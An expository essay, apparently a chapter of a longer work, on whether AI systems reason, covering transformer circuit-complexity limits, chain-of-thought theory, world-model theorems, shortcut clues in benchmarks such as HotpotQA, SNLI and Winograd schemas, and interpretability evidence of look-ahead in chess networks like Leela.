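Levesque's argument shows that a small machine must compute a sum, but not how many sequential steps it must take. This number matters for reasoning, because reasoning consists of steps that depend on earlier ones. Addition and multiplication need surprisingly few sequential steps. Circuits can multiply numbers of any length in a fixed number of layers by doing many operations in parallel.

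The same question arises about the *transformer*, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. Each layer updates every word or piece of a word using information from others in the text, all at the same time. A longer text requires more computation in each layer, but the number of layers stays the same. A forward pass, which is one run through the layers, therefore allows only a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the problem is.

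*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what researchers have proved about this limit. The central theorem is that every problem a transformer can solve in one pass belongs to a class called TC0. This class contains the yes-or-no problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The circuits may use AND, OR and NOT gates, as well as majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. The proof replaces each part of each transformer layer with a small circuit and joins the circuits together. It assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the network grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length.

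The limit on the number of gates is meant to exclude machines like Block's. A circuit with a separate gate for every possible input is a lookup table, and it needs only a few layers. So without the limit, no yes-or-no problem with inputs of a fixed length would require many steps in sequence.

Some problems can be solved without the sequence of steps they seem to need. Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, give the example of deciding whether the string 00110 contains an even number of ones. One method is to start with "even", read the digits one at a time and switch between "even" and "odd" at each 1. The third digit changes the answer to "odd" and the fourth changes it back, so after five steps the answer is "even". But majority gates can count all the ones at once, and a few more layers can check whether the count is even. As with Nim, people might reasonably have thought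 the task needed many steps until somebody found a quicker method.

For other problems nobody has found one. *Horn-clause satisfiability* asks whether a set of facts and if-then rules can all be true together. Suppose A and B are true, and we have these rules in a jumbled order:

- If B and E, then F.
- If A and D, then E.
- A and F cannot both be true.
- If A and B, then C.
- If B and C, then D.

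At first we can use only the fourth rule, which gives C. From C we can derive D, then E, then F. F contradicts the third rule, so the answer is no. Each step depends on the one before it. With a thousand rules, the chain might have nearly a thousand steps, but a network has a fixed number of layers.

Written reasoning can get around this limit, because the model can write down C, read it on the next pass, write down D, and so on. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much this adds. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the steps add little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can imitate any *finite automaton*, a simple machine like the even-odd counter that reads one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. If it can grow as any fixed power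 of the length, an idealized transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, which include Horn-clause satisfiability. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

The proof treats the text as a computer's memory. On each pass, the model writes a record of one step of the computation. To find what a memory location holds, the model looks back for the last step that used that location. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) credits Li and colleagues with the related result that written steps let a network of fixed depth solve inherently sequential problems that would otherwise need more and more layers.

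Researchers have proved that a single pass stays within TC0 and that enough written steps reach all of P. But the conclusion that a single pass cannot solve Horn-clause satisfiability also depends on the unproved assumption that P is larger than TC0. Horn-clause satisfiability is among the hardest problems in P, in the sense that a suitable shallow circuit for it would yield shallow circuits for everything else in P. Most experts believe that no such circuit exists, but as of August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed the question as open. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) likewise calls it "a central open problem" to show that some explicit problem is too hard for TC0 circuits of manageable size.

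Other limits need no such assumption. If the numbers in the network have a fixed precision, a single pass can compute only what shallow circuits without majority gates can compute. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that such circuits cannot determine, for strings of every length, whether most digits are ones. Kolaitis and Sengupta also cite a 2024 paper by Chen, Peng and Wu, who proved that written steps give an advantage to transformers in which each word can draw only on earlier ones, as in today's language models. The task in their proof is to apply several functions in a row, each to the result of the last.

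If P is larger than TC0, then Horn-clause satisfiability requires a chain of steps that gets longer as the problem does. This would hold in practice for every machine of manageable size, including brains, and it is about as close as anyone has come to proving that a task requires reasoning. An ordinary computer program can take the steps internally, so the task still would not require *written* reasoning. The theorems also concern problems that grow without limit. A particular network might solve every problem of a practical length in one pass, and the theorems don't determine the length at which it would start to fail.

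Experiments fit the theory, though they don't test it directly. Lee and colleagues gave language models ten kinds of task, such as keeping track of objects that people swap. They varied the number of steps (in this example, swaps) and the number of possible states, which here depends on the number of objects. For each model, they found the length of written reasoning at which it was most accurate. Averaged over eleven models, this length had a correlation of 0.80 with the number of steps and only 0.23 with the number of states. We would expect this if models use the text to keep track of a sequence, although a model might write more about a longer problem without needing to.

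### A proof that capable agents contain a world model

A task can also require knowledge. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that no agent can be good at a wide enough range of goals without having learned how its environment works. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks had proposed that an intelligent machine could respond to what it senses without learning an internal representation of its surroundings, because the world is its own best model.

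*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) criticizes researchers' use of "world model" for many different things. Here the term means specifically a model that gives, for every situation and action, the approximate probability of each situation that might come next.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of situations, that the agent can see which one it is in, that the probabilities never change, and that there are at least two actions to choose from. It also assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other, which excludes irreversible accidents. The agent follows a fixed rule that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. Goals can have up to n parts to achieve in order, and can offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine or find an engineer". For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least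 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

From the agent's choices alone, one can then estimate any transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For example, if the true probability is 0.5, the failure rate is 10%, and the agent can handle goals with 101 parts, the estimate is off by at most 0.075. With 10,001 parts, it is off by at most 0.0075. Even an agent that fails most of the time must contain an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

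The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose we want to know how often a robot's gripper succeeds in holding a cup. We give the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways, by holding the cup at most 60 times in 100 attempts or by holding it more than 60 times. We set up the task so that the robot's first action shows which way it has chosen. A competent robot chooses the more likely outcome. If we vary the number 60 until the robot changes its choice, we learn roughly how often the gripper works. We have not looked inside the robot or watched the gripper, so the information must have come from the robot's rule for choosing.

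The result does not cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the probabilities. Real agents also seem unlikely to meet the theorem's standard for every goal. In the team's experiment, which used a randomly generated environment with 20 situations and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals. The researchers could still recover a good model, and its average error shrank at about the rate the theorem predicts as the agents learned to handle longer goals. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, act partly at random, or have less general abilities.

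This is a requirement in principle, since it holds for any agent that meets the conditions, whatever its design or size. The theorem can be this general because the requirement is weak. Richens and colleagues stress that it shows only that the agent's rule for choosing actions contains a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. Even a lookup table like Block's, which lists the right action for every history and goal, would satisfy the theorem. We could extract an accurate world model from such a table, although it does no reasoning when it picks an action.

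## Whether solving the test is solving the task

Much of the difficulty with Deep Blue was that people disagreed about whether it thought. Researchers can avoid that dispute by building a system that lacks some capacity by design and testing whether it succeeds anyway. If it does, critics cannot claim that it had the capacity after all, but they can still object that it did not really do the task, because it has only been observed passing a test.

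### A reader that cannot combine two paragraphs

The clearest experiment of this kind used HotpotQA, a collection of about 113,000 questions on Wikipedia articles. Its makers showed crowd workers two related paragraphs and encouraged them to write a question that needs both. In the usual version of the test, a system receives the question, the two paragraphs, and eight more that a search program picked because their wording resembles the question's. The system is supposed to reason in two steps, finding a fact in one paragraph and using it to find the answer in another.

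In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019), Min, Wallace and colleagues built a model that could not combine information from different paragraphs. Each question came with ten paragraphs, and the model, based on the 2018 language model BERT, processed each one separately alongside the question. For each paragraph, it produced an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. The program then chose the answer from the paragraph with the lowest score. The model still scored 67 F1, a measure that gives 100 if every answer has exactly the right words and partial credit for overlap. The best system on the public leaderboard at the time scored just under 70.

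One question shows how this was possible. It asks for the former name of the animal protected by the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala, a nature reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Of the ten paragraphs provided, one explains that the reserve protects bonobos, and another gives their former name, pygmy chimpanzee. The other eight describe places with similar French names, such as an old quarry in northern France and a wildlife refuge in Louisiana. Only one of the ten is about an animal, so a reader can copy the former name from it without learning what the reserve protects.

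Most of the question hardly mattered either. Min and colleagues cut each question to the five words starting with "what" or "who", so this one would become "What is the former name". The model's score fell only to 52.

Min and colleagues also tested people on 200 "bridge" questions, in which one paragraph leads to another. Graduate students in language processing scored 87.37 F1 with all ten paragraphs. A different group, who were missing one of the two supposedly necessary paragraphs, scored 82.06. To find out why the loss was so small, Min and colleagues went through 100 bridge questions by hand.

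| What a reader needs | Questions out of 100 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | 27 | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology? (The paragraphs mention several universities.) |
| One paragraph, because the distractors are weak | 35 | Which government position did the actress who played Corliss Archer hold? (Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held one.) |
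| One paragraph, because part of the question is redundant | 26 | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? (It had only one founder.) |
| One paragraph, because the question has only one part | 8 | When did the band Poison release a certain album? |

The remaining four questions had wrong or ambiguous answers. The students lost only about five points without the second paragraph, although 27% of the questions in this sample needed it. Presumably they sometimes already knew the answer or guessed correctly among two or three universities.

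So whether a two-part question takes two steps to answer depends on the evidence that comes with it. Wikipedia mentions many actresses who held government positions, so someone who has to search all of it may need both steps to answer the question about Corliss Archer. If the same is true of all 35 questions with weak distractors, the number that need both paragraphs rises from 27 to 62. Some other questions in HotpotQA needed both paragraphs even with the ten supplied. The single-paragraph model did little better than chance when it had to compare two things, for example to say whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first.

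The obvious fix is to use harder distractors. Min and colleagues took the 50 Wikipedia paragraphs closest in wording to each question and kept the eight that their own model rated most likely to contain the answer. The model's score dropped from 67 to 47, but rose to 60 after they retrained it on questions with the new kind of distractor. They then matched the distractors to the type of answer, so that a question about a person came with paragraphs about eight other people. On these questions the model scored 41 before retraining and 58 after. The new distractors had removed the clues the original model used, and the retrained model learned to use others.

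The score fell to 38 when the system had to search all of Wikipedia, but much of that drop came from failures of search. The program never found the paragraph on bonobos because the question does not contain that word. When Min and colleagues added the two correct paragraphs to 500 from the search, the model scored 53. A low score on a harder version of a test can therefore have causes unrelated to the capacity in question.

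All this shows what a system could do without combining paragraphs, but not how the leading systems of the time, which could combine them, got their answers. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, split 1,000 of the questions into their two steps and gave each step separately to three such systems. One question asks when Guns N' Roses promoted a film that stars Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. One system correctly answered 1999, but when asked to identify the film, it named *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. The systems failed at least one of the two steps on 50% to 60% of the questions they got right, or on 38% to 49% if near misses count as correct.

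### Judging an inference from one of its two sentences

Tests of *natural language inference* had this trouble before HotpotQA did. In this task, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Some researchers thought that doing this perfectly would require something close to full human understanding.

For the largest tests, crowd workers read a first sentence and wrote a second sentence for each of three labels. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple program on only the second sentences. It used the words and pairs of words in each sentence and almost no information about their order. On SNLI, a test based on photo captions, it chose the right label 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label.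 On MultiNLI, which draws on more varied sources, it scored about 53%, compared with 35%.

The workers' habits had given the labels away. One first sentence describes a woman selling bamboo sticks while she talks to two men on a loading dock. For a sentence that follows, the worker wrote that there are at least three people there. For a neutral one, the worker added a purpose, that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family. For a contradiction, the worker put in a "not". Across the whole test, vague words such as "outdoors" suggested that the sentence follows, long sentences tended to be neutral, and "nobody" or "sleeping" suggested a contradiction. (So did "cat", probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs.)

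In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of experiment on ten datasets at about the same time, with a stronger model. On six of the datasets, the model scored higher than it would have by always guessing the most common label. It reached 69% on SNLI, and on one dataset it did better than any published system that was given both sentences.

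Judging whether one sentence follows from another requires knowing both, and nobody has concluded otherwise. "A boy is crying" follows from one first sentence and contradicts another. A system that sees only "A boy is crying" must give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. The task therefore requires the first sentence, even if a system can score 67% or even 100% on a particular test without it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, a 2023 paper, makes this point by calling the one-sentence problem "ill-defined".

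*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) notes that classifiers that see only one sentence still beat random guessing on items they were not trained on. The information they use must therefore be in the way people wrote the data.

### The Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque, who devised the Summation Room, proposed a test in 2010 meant to rule out clues of this sort. It consists of pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", the word "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" means the suitcase. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. Any clue that does not depend on the changed word, such as a habit of picking the nearest noun, points to the same answer in both versions, so it will be right half the time.

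Levesque called these pairs Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who wrote the first one. He ruled out pairs that could be solved by word association. For example, "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" is unsuitable because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. People get about 95% of the schemas right and hardly notice there is anything to work out. It seemed reasonable to think that a machine would need common sense to do as well.

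*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best entry in the challenge's only competition, in 2016, scored 58% on a preliminary set of pronoun problems. In May 2019 a system built by Kocijan scored 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another had passed 90%. Both relied on language models trained on large amounts of text.

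In February 2011, Hofstadter wrote to Ernest Davis, who had composed most of the schemas, that the Winograd Schema Challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no progress on understanding. Kocijan and his co-authors, who include Davis and Gary Marcus, say he was right. They judge that the test was natural for people and easy to score but did not test common sense adequately. They also say it was a mistake to assume that working out what a pronoun refers to requires common-sense knowledge.

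These are separate conclusions, and the one about the test is much better supported. A few hundred sentences about trophies and suitcases cover very little of what people know, and a system might handle them all and still be hopeless at planning how to pack a van. But we can conclude that resolving the pronouns takes no common-sense knowledge only if we know that the successful systems had none of the relevant kind. Kocijan and colleagues point to the nonsense that language models often produced in 2022. That was evidence that the models lacked broad and reliable common sense, but a model may still have learned that large things do not fit into small ones, which is all the knowledge needed to resolve the trophy sentence.

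Flaws in the sentences explain part of the success. In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) found that word association could settle 13.5% of them, despite the test's rules against this. For example, one sentence mentions a tree that fell through a roof and says that "it" needs repairing. Word association favors the roof, because people talk about repairing roofs far more often than trees. But a system that got all of these sentences right and guessed the rest would score only about 57%, so something subtler must have taken scores above 90%.

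Trichelair and colleagues also swapped the names in 131 sentences, which swaps the correct answer too. For example, a sentence in which Emma failed to pass the ball to Janie became one in which Janie failed to pass it to Emma. The best language model they tried, a version of GPT-2, scored 68% before the swap and 62% after it. It should have changed its answer every time, but did so only 63% of the time. So part of its score came from the names, which should not matter.

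### Systems that could ignore half the problem but did not

Even if one system can pass a test without reading the first sentence, other systems that pass may still be reading it. Gururangan and colleagues came close to denying this. They divided SNLI into "easy" items, which their program had got right from the second sentence alone, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. Three leading systems that were given both sentences scored about 93% on the easy items and about 70% on the hard ones. They took this to show that the systems relied heavily on the workers' habits. But 70% is about twice what guessing would give, and the hard items are the ones where the second sentence alone had misled their program, so the systems were probably using the first sentence too.

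Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested the argument. They collected problems already solved by a model given only one sentence, or by a model that ignored most word order. They kept the target sentence and rewrote the context so that the correct label changed. In one problem, a girl walks an ox through a lush green field, which contradicts the target sentence that she is riding it in a desert. In the rewritten version, she sits on the ox as it carries her through the Sahara, so the target sentence follows. A system that used the target sentence alone would repeat its old answer and be wrong.

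Srikanth and Rudinger made 600 of these problems and gave them to RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that they had trained on the original flawed data. It got at least 75% right for seven of the eight kinds of change, but only 42% for the eighth, which turned a neutral pair into one where the second sentence follows from the first. A simple word-counting model that saw the complete problems scored 16% on one half of the set and 24% on the other. RoBERTa had therefore learned to use the context even though it could have done fairly well without it. They compare it to a student whose practice questions allow cheating but who may learn the subject anyway. They call success on partial input an "agnostic warning sign" because it shows only that a system *might* be ignoring something important.

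The same method works for multiple-choice questions. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, searched existing tests for pairs of questions that could share the same two answer choices, such as "the sun" and "the rain", with a different one correct for each question. A model that used only the answer choices would get half of the questions right. They ranked 12 language models on the resulting 820 questions and on the original tests, and the two rankings were almost the same. So no model owed its rank to exploiting the answer choices unusually well. The result is weaker evidence that the models did not exploit them at all, because if every model had done so to the same degree, all their scores would have fallen together on the new questions and the ranking would have stayed the same.

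### Tests that pass the check and are still flawed

Researchers also conclude too quickly that a test is sound if systems fail it when they see only part of each problem. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built a counterexample in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They made three copies of every SNLI item, replaced the first sentence of each copy with a different label ("Entailment", "Neutral" or "Contradiction"), and made that label the correct answer. A system that sees only the second sentence gets it three times with three different correct answers, so it can do no better than chance, but a system that sees both sentences can copy the answer from the first.

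Checking the first sentence alone would expose that version, so they made another with a code word in each sentence. If the first sentence contains A, then B in the second means that the second follows from the first, F means a contradiction and D means neutral. If the first contains C, then D means that the second follows, B means a contradiction and F means neutral. A third set of codes works the same way. Neither code word gives any information about the answer without the other, so neither partial-input test detects the pattern, yet a system can get a perfect score without understanding any of the sentences.

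Real tests contain milder cases. Feng and colleagues took a model that saw only the second sentence of each pair and gave it one more word, the last noun of the first sentence. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, which means that it solved about 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. In one item the added word was "camera", and the model correctly labeled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction. Children who face a camera in the training data tend to be smiling, so the model could use that correlation to find the answer without making an inference.

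A partial-input test can also miss clues that a stronger system would find. In SWAG, a system picks the most likely continuation of a story. A machine wrote the wrong endings, and a set of simple classifiers filtered out those that were easy to spot. Trichelair and colleagues found that BERT, a later system, could still detect the machine-written endings. It chose the right ending 70% of the time without seeing the story, compared with 81% when it saw the story and 25% for guessing.

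The same thing is still happening with pictures. *OmniVCBench* (2026) contains questions about cell biology images, each with six possible answers. On a sample of 300, the model GPT-5.6-sol got 57.3% right with the images and 34.7% without them. Two small models scored 13.7% without the images, slightly below the 16.7% expected from guessing, so a check using only those models would have found no shortcuts. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026), a paper about medical images, treats a partial-input score as a lower bound on the information available. Test makers now often run this check in advance. *HumanSightBench* (2026), for example, removed or rewrote questions whose answers could be inferred without the picture, but such a check can't show whether a later model will know enough to answer the remaining questions without it.

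### Answering without the question

Stronger language models can succeed when given only part of a problem by doing more work, although in every case so far such success looks like a way of avoiding work. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models the answer choices from three well-known multiple-choice tests without the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the models clearly did better than they would have by always choosing the most common letter.

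One possible explanation is that the models had memorized the tests. To check, the researchers supplied the question but made the choices useless, for instance by printing the correct answer four times, so that a model would have to remember the right letter. The models scored hardly any better than they would have by always choosing the most common correct letter. Next, the researchers showed the models one choice at a time. On two of the tests, the models did worse than when they saw all four choices together, so they were apparently comparing them. Finally, the researchers asked a model to guess the missing question and then answer the question it had guessed. They examined 43 cases in which the model reached the correct answer through a question that made sense. In 42% of these, the guessed question had the same meaning as the original.

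A larger follow-up, *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025), tested 12 newer models on 1,000 questions from each of three tests, which ranged from school science to graduate subjects. Each model took every test with and without the questions, and with and without written reasoning. All of them beat guessing when they saw only the choices. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on the school science test, ARC, where guessing would give about 25%. Written reasoning significantly improved scores in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and test when the models saw the whole problem, but in only 15 when they saw just the choices.

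The researchers then read 180 pieces of written reasoning from three of the models, half from correct answers and half from incorrect ones. Some of it was as shallow as critics had feared. One model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out choices that were false in themselves, such as that spiders eat grass, or tried to work out what the question must have been. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time on ARC if it then chose the right answer, and 9% of the time if it chose the wrong one. On MMLU, a test of college subjects, the figures were 77% and 13%.

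The 83% covers only the cases in which a model wrote down a guess at the question, so it is not the share of all right answers that the models found this way. The models may also have seen some of the questions in training, although none of the guesses matched a question word for word. And what a model writes may not be how it reached its answer, though these texts passed three standard checks. Even so, the gap between 83% and 9% is hard to explain if the guesses had no effect on the answers.

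Suppose people see only the answer choices to a test question: Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. One person might choose the soda can because it is the only drink. Another might notice that the other three are hard to recycle, infer that the question is about recycling, and choose the soda can for that reason. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) use this example in *BenchMarker* to argue that only the first person has taken a shortcut. Their program flags a question as having a shortcut only if models can answer it from the choices alone but guess wrongly what the question was.

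Taking away the question thus removes information rather than a capacity. Min and colleagues built the HotpotQA model in a way that prevented it from combining paragraphs. A language model without the question can still reason, and may have to reason more than the test was meant to require. Its success shows that those items can be solved without reading the question, but gives no support to the idea that they can be solved without reasoning.

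A real shortcut is sometimes easy to remove. One question asked what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat and offered a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. A model that saw only these choices picked the engine, the correct answer, because the other three belong in a kitchen. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger replaced the engine with a gas stove, and the model then wrongly chose the bottle. Large-scale repairs go less smoothly. MMLU-Pro used a language model to write additional wrong answers for MMLU, which lowered scores, but the *BenchMarker* audit found that some of the new answers were implausible and others were actually correct.

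### From the test to the task

Feng and colleagues describe a convention in their field by which a collection of problems defines a task, so that anyone who reproduces the answers has solved it. A model that reads one paragraph at a time scored 67 on HotpotQA, which shows that a system can reach that score without combining facts. It does not show that HotpotQA's questions can be answered without combining facts, as it would if the convention were right. Only a score above 67 can therefore be evidence that a system combines facts, and that threshold will rise if someone builds a better single-paragraph reader.

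A task can require a capacity even if most of its problems do not. If 27 of every 100 questions require information from two paragraphs, a system that can use only one paragraph will get many of those 27 wrong. Its score may still be close to its rivals' when all of them score below 70, as they did in 2019. But it cannot match a system that answers almost every question correctly unless it has another way to answer the 27, such as already knowing the facts.

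For the same reason, a system that succeeds without some capacity is evidence against the claim that the task requires that capacity only if the system succeeds across the whole task. It must also solve new problems, including ones altered so that the known clues point to the wrong answer. Researchers have since altered mathematics problems and stories about false beliefs in this way. The single-paragraph reader did badly when the distractors changed and needed retraining to recover. The Nim machine does not have this weakness, because its rule works however an opponent sets out the matches.

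## Whether the system really did without thinking

Min and colleagues could be sure that their HotpotQA model did not combine paragraphs, because they had built it to read only one at a time. Nobody can be that sure about what most neural networks do. The makers choose the training data and the number of layers, but training determines what the network computes, often in ways they cannot describe. So the premise that a system does not think needs its own evidence, and the kind of evidence depends on which of four things people think is missing.

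| What the system lacks | How to check |
|---|---|
| Written steps | Read what it writes before its answer |
| A programmed search | Read its code |
| Intermediate steps of any kind | Study what it computes internally |
| Understanding | See whether its skill carries over to related tasks |

We can easily establish that a system writes no steps or has no search program, but it may still take intermediate steps. People solve problems in their heads, and *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the physicist Stephen Hawking could still reason after he lost the ability to speak. Similarly, a network with no search program may have learned to do something like a search during training, since its layers run one after another and each can use the results of the one before. Yet people often assume that a system does not look ahead if nobody programmed it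 to search. Researchers have examined this inference most closely in chess.

### A chess network with no search program

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million games played by people on the chess website Lichess. They used Stockfish, a chess program that searches ahead, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which produced about 15 billion estimates. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to predict those estimates. The resulting program plays whichever legal move the network predicts has the highest chance of winning. No part of it goes through the opponent's possible replies.

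The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. In blitz, each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, most of which require a sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it could not have reached that score by remembering positions.

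Unlike Deep Blue, this network looks like an example of a machine that plays strong chess without working anything out. Ruoss and colleagues write that it "cannot explicitly plan ahead" and therefore relies entirely on good estimates. That is true by design if "explicitly" means "with a search program". But readers could easily take it to mean that the network does not look ahead at all, which Ruoss and colleagues had not checked. They mention elsewhere that a transformer might learn to carry out a search-like calculation across its layers. They also compared smaller networks of equal size but different depth, and accuracy on puzzles was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight and 81.3% with sixteen. If the network calculates internally, one would expect accuracy to rise with depth, because more layers allow more steps in sequence. It did rise from four layers to sixteen,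 but it fell from two to four, and depth can help a network in other ways.

Many readers objected that the rating came from fast games. A person plays better with more time, whereas this network does the same amount of computation however long the clock runs. Beating people at blitz might therefore show only that it is as good as they are at playing by intuition. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" partly because nobody has tested such a network at the slow pace of serious tournaments. The rating also fell to 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more than people do, or that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. The objection about fast games is fair as a point about which task the network has solved, but it has no bearing on whether the network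 thinks.

In *Grand-master Level Chess without Search* (2024), the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg raises a better objection. He argues that the system involves a great deal of search, nearly all of it before the first game. Stockfish spent a twentieth of a second on each move it judged, and Goldberg estimates that it can examine about 250,000 positions in that time. For 15 billion moves, this comes to nearly four quadrillion positions. Ruoss and colleagues put the computing time at 8,864 days, or about 24 years.

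Even during play, the system used a little search. The network estimated a 100% chance of winning for both quick and slow wins, so it could not distinguish them. Goldberg points out that a player relying on these estimates could move two rooks around aimlessly forever against a lone king. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move when the network's five best moves all had estimates above 99%. This matters little for the question of thinking, because Stockfish took over only in positions that were practically won.

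### What researchers found inside Leela

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network alone has a Lichess rating above 2600. It is a transformer with 15 layers that keeps a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, and each layer updates all of them.

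In one puzzle, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A player who looks ahead thinks of the rook move before choosing the knight move. If the network also looks ahead, it should have information about h4 while it is choosing its first move, and disturbing that information should make it less likely to choose the knight move.

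Jenner and colleagues tested this with *activation patching*, which takes three runs of the network:

1. They run it on the puzzle.
2. They run it on a copy of the puzzle with one small change, such as an extra piece, that makes a different move best.
3. They run it on the original puzzle again, but at one layer they replace the activations for a single square with those from the changed copy. The remaining layers then run as usual.

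If the correct move becomes much less likely in the third run, the replaced activations contained information the network needed. The researchers chose changes to the chess position that had a large effect on Leela but hardly any on a weaker network, so that the test would detect something more sophisticated than simple rules of thumb.

They measured the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct move. In layer 10, disturbing the square where the player's second move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct *first* move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the other square with the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the one where the first move lands. Disturbing that square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough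 to reduce 50% to 37%.

The important square also changes from layer to layer. In the early layers it is the one that differs between the two boards, in the middle layers the one where the second move lands, and in the last layers the one where the first move lands. Jenner and colleagues found a component in layer 12 that often carries information from the second move's square to the first move's square. When they set one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. The network therefore seems to compute something about its second move and then use it to choose the first, which is a short piece of reasoning.

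The researchers also trained a *probe*, a small program that learns to read a particular fact from a network's activations. The probe identified the square where the second move would land 92% of the time. A powerful enough probe might solve the puzzle itself instead of reading the answer from the network, so they trained another on a copy of Leela with random parameters. That probe was right 15% of the time.

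The choice of puzzles limits what these results show. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela could solve and the weaker network could not. This is a sensible way to find any look-ahead, but it cannot show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. The selection also favored sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a piece, compared with 47% of the original collection. The effects were weaker in the other selected puzzles.

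Solving puzzles and playing well are also different skills. Miłosz and colleagues trained a newer Leela network further in several ways. The version they trained only on puzzles improved most at tactics, but its playing strength fell by about 260 rating points. The kind of look-ahead Jenner and colleagues found may therefore explain only part of how Leela plays.

### Later studies of Leela

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested whether the same network considers moves further ahead. Disturbing the square of the player's third move also affected the choice of the first in most kinds of puzzle. There was some trace of the fourth move too, though a probe could seldom identify it. Cruz also studied 609 positions in which the network was almost evenly divided between two promising lines of play. Disturbing the second move of one line often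 made the network more likely to start the other, as we would expect if it was comparing them.

Cruz concedes that these results cannot settle whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. The distinction may matter less than it seems. McDermott argued about Deep Blue that any intelligent process must consist of steps that are not intelligent, and recognizing a pattern could be one of them. If the network works out an intermediate result and its choice depends on that result, it is reasoning, even if each step is only recognition. It would not be reasoning if it recognized the whole combination at once, including the second move. That seems less likely given the order in which the squares become important and the effect of cutting one link between them, but the experiments do not exclude it.

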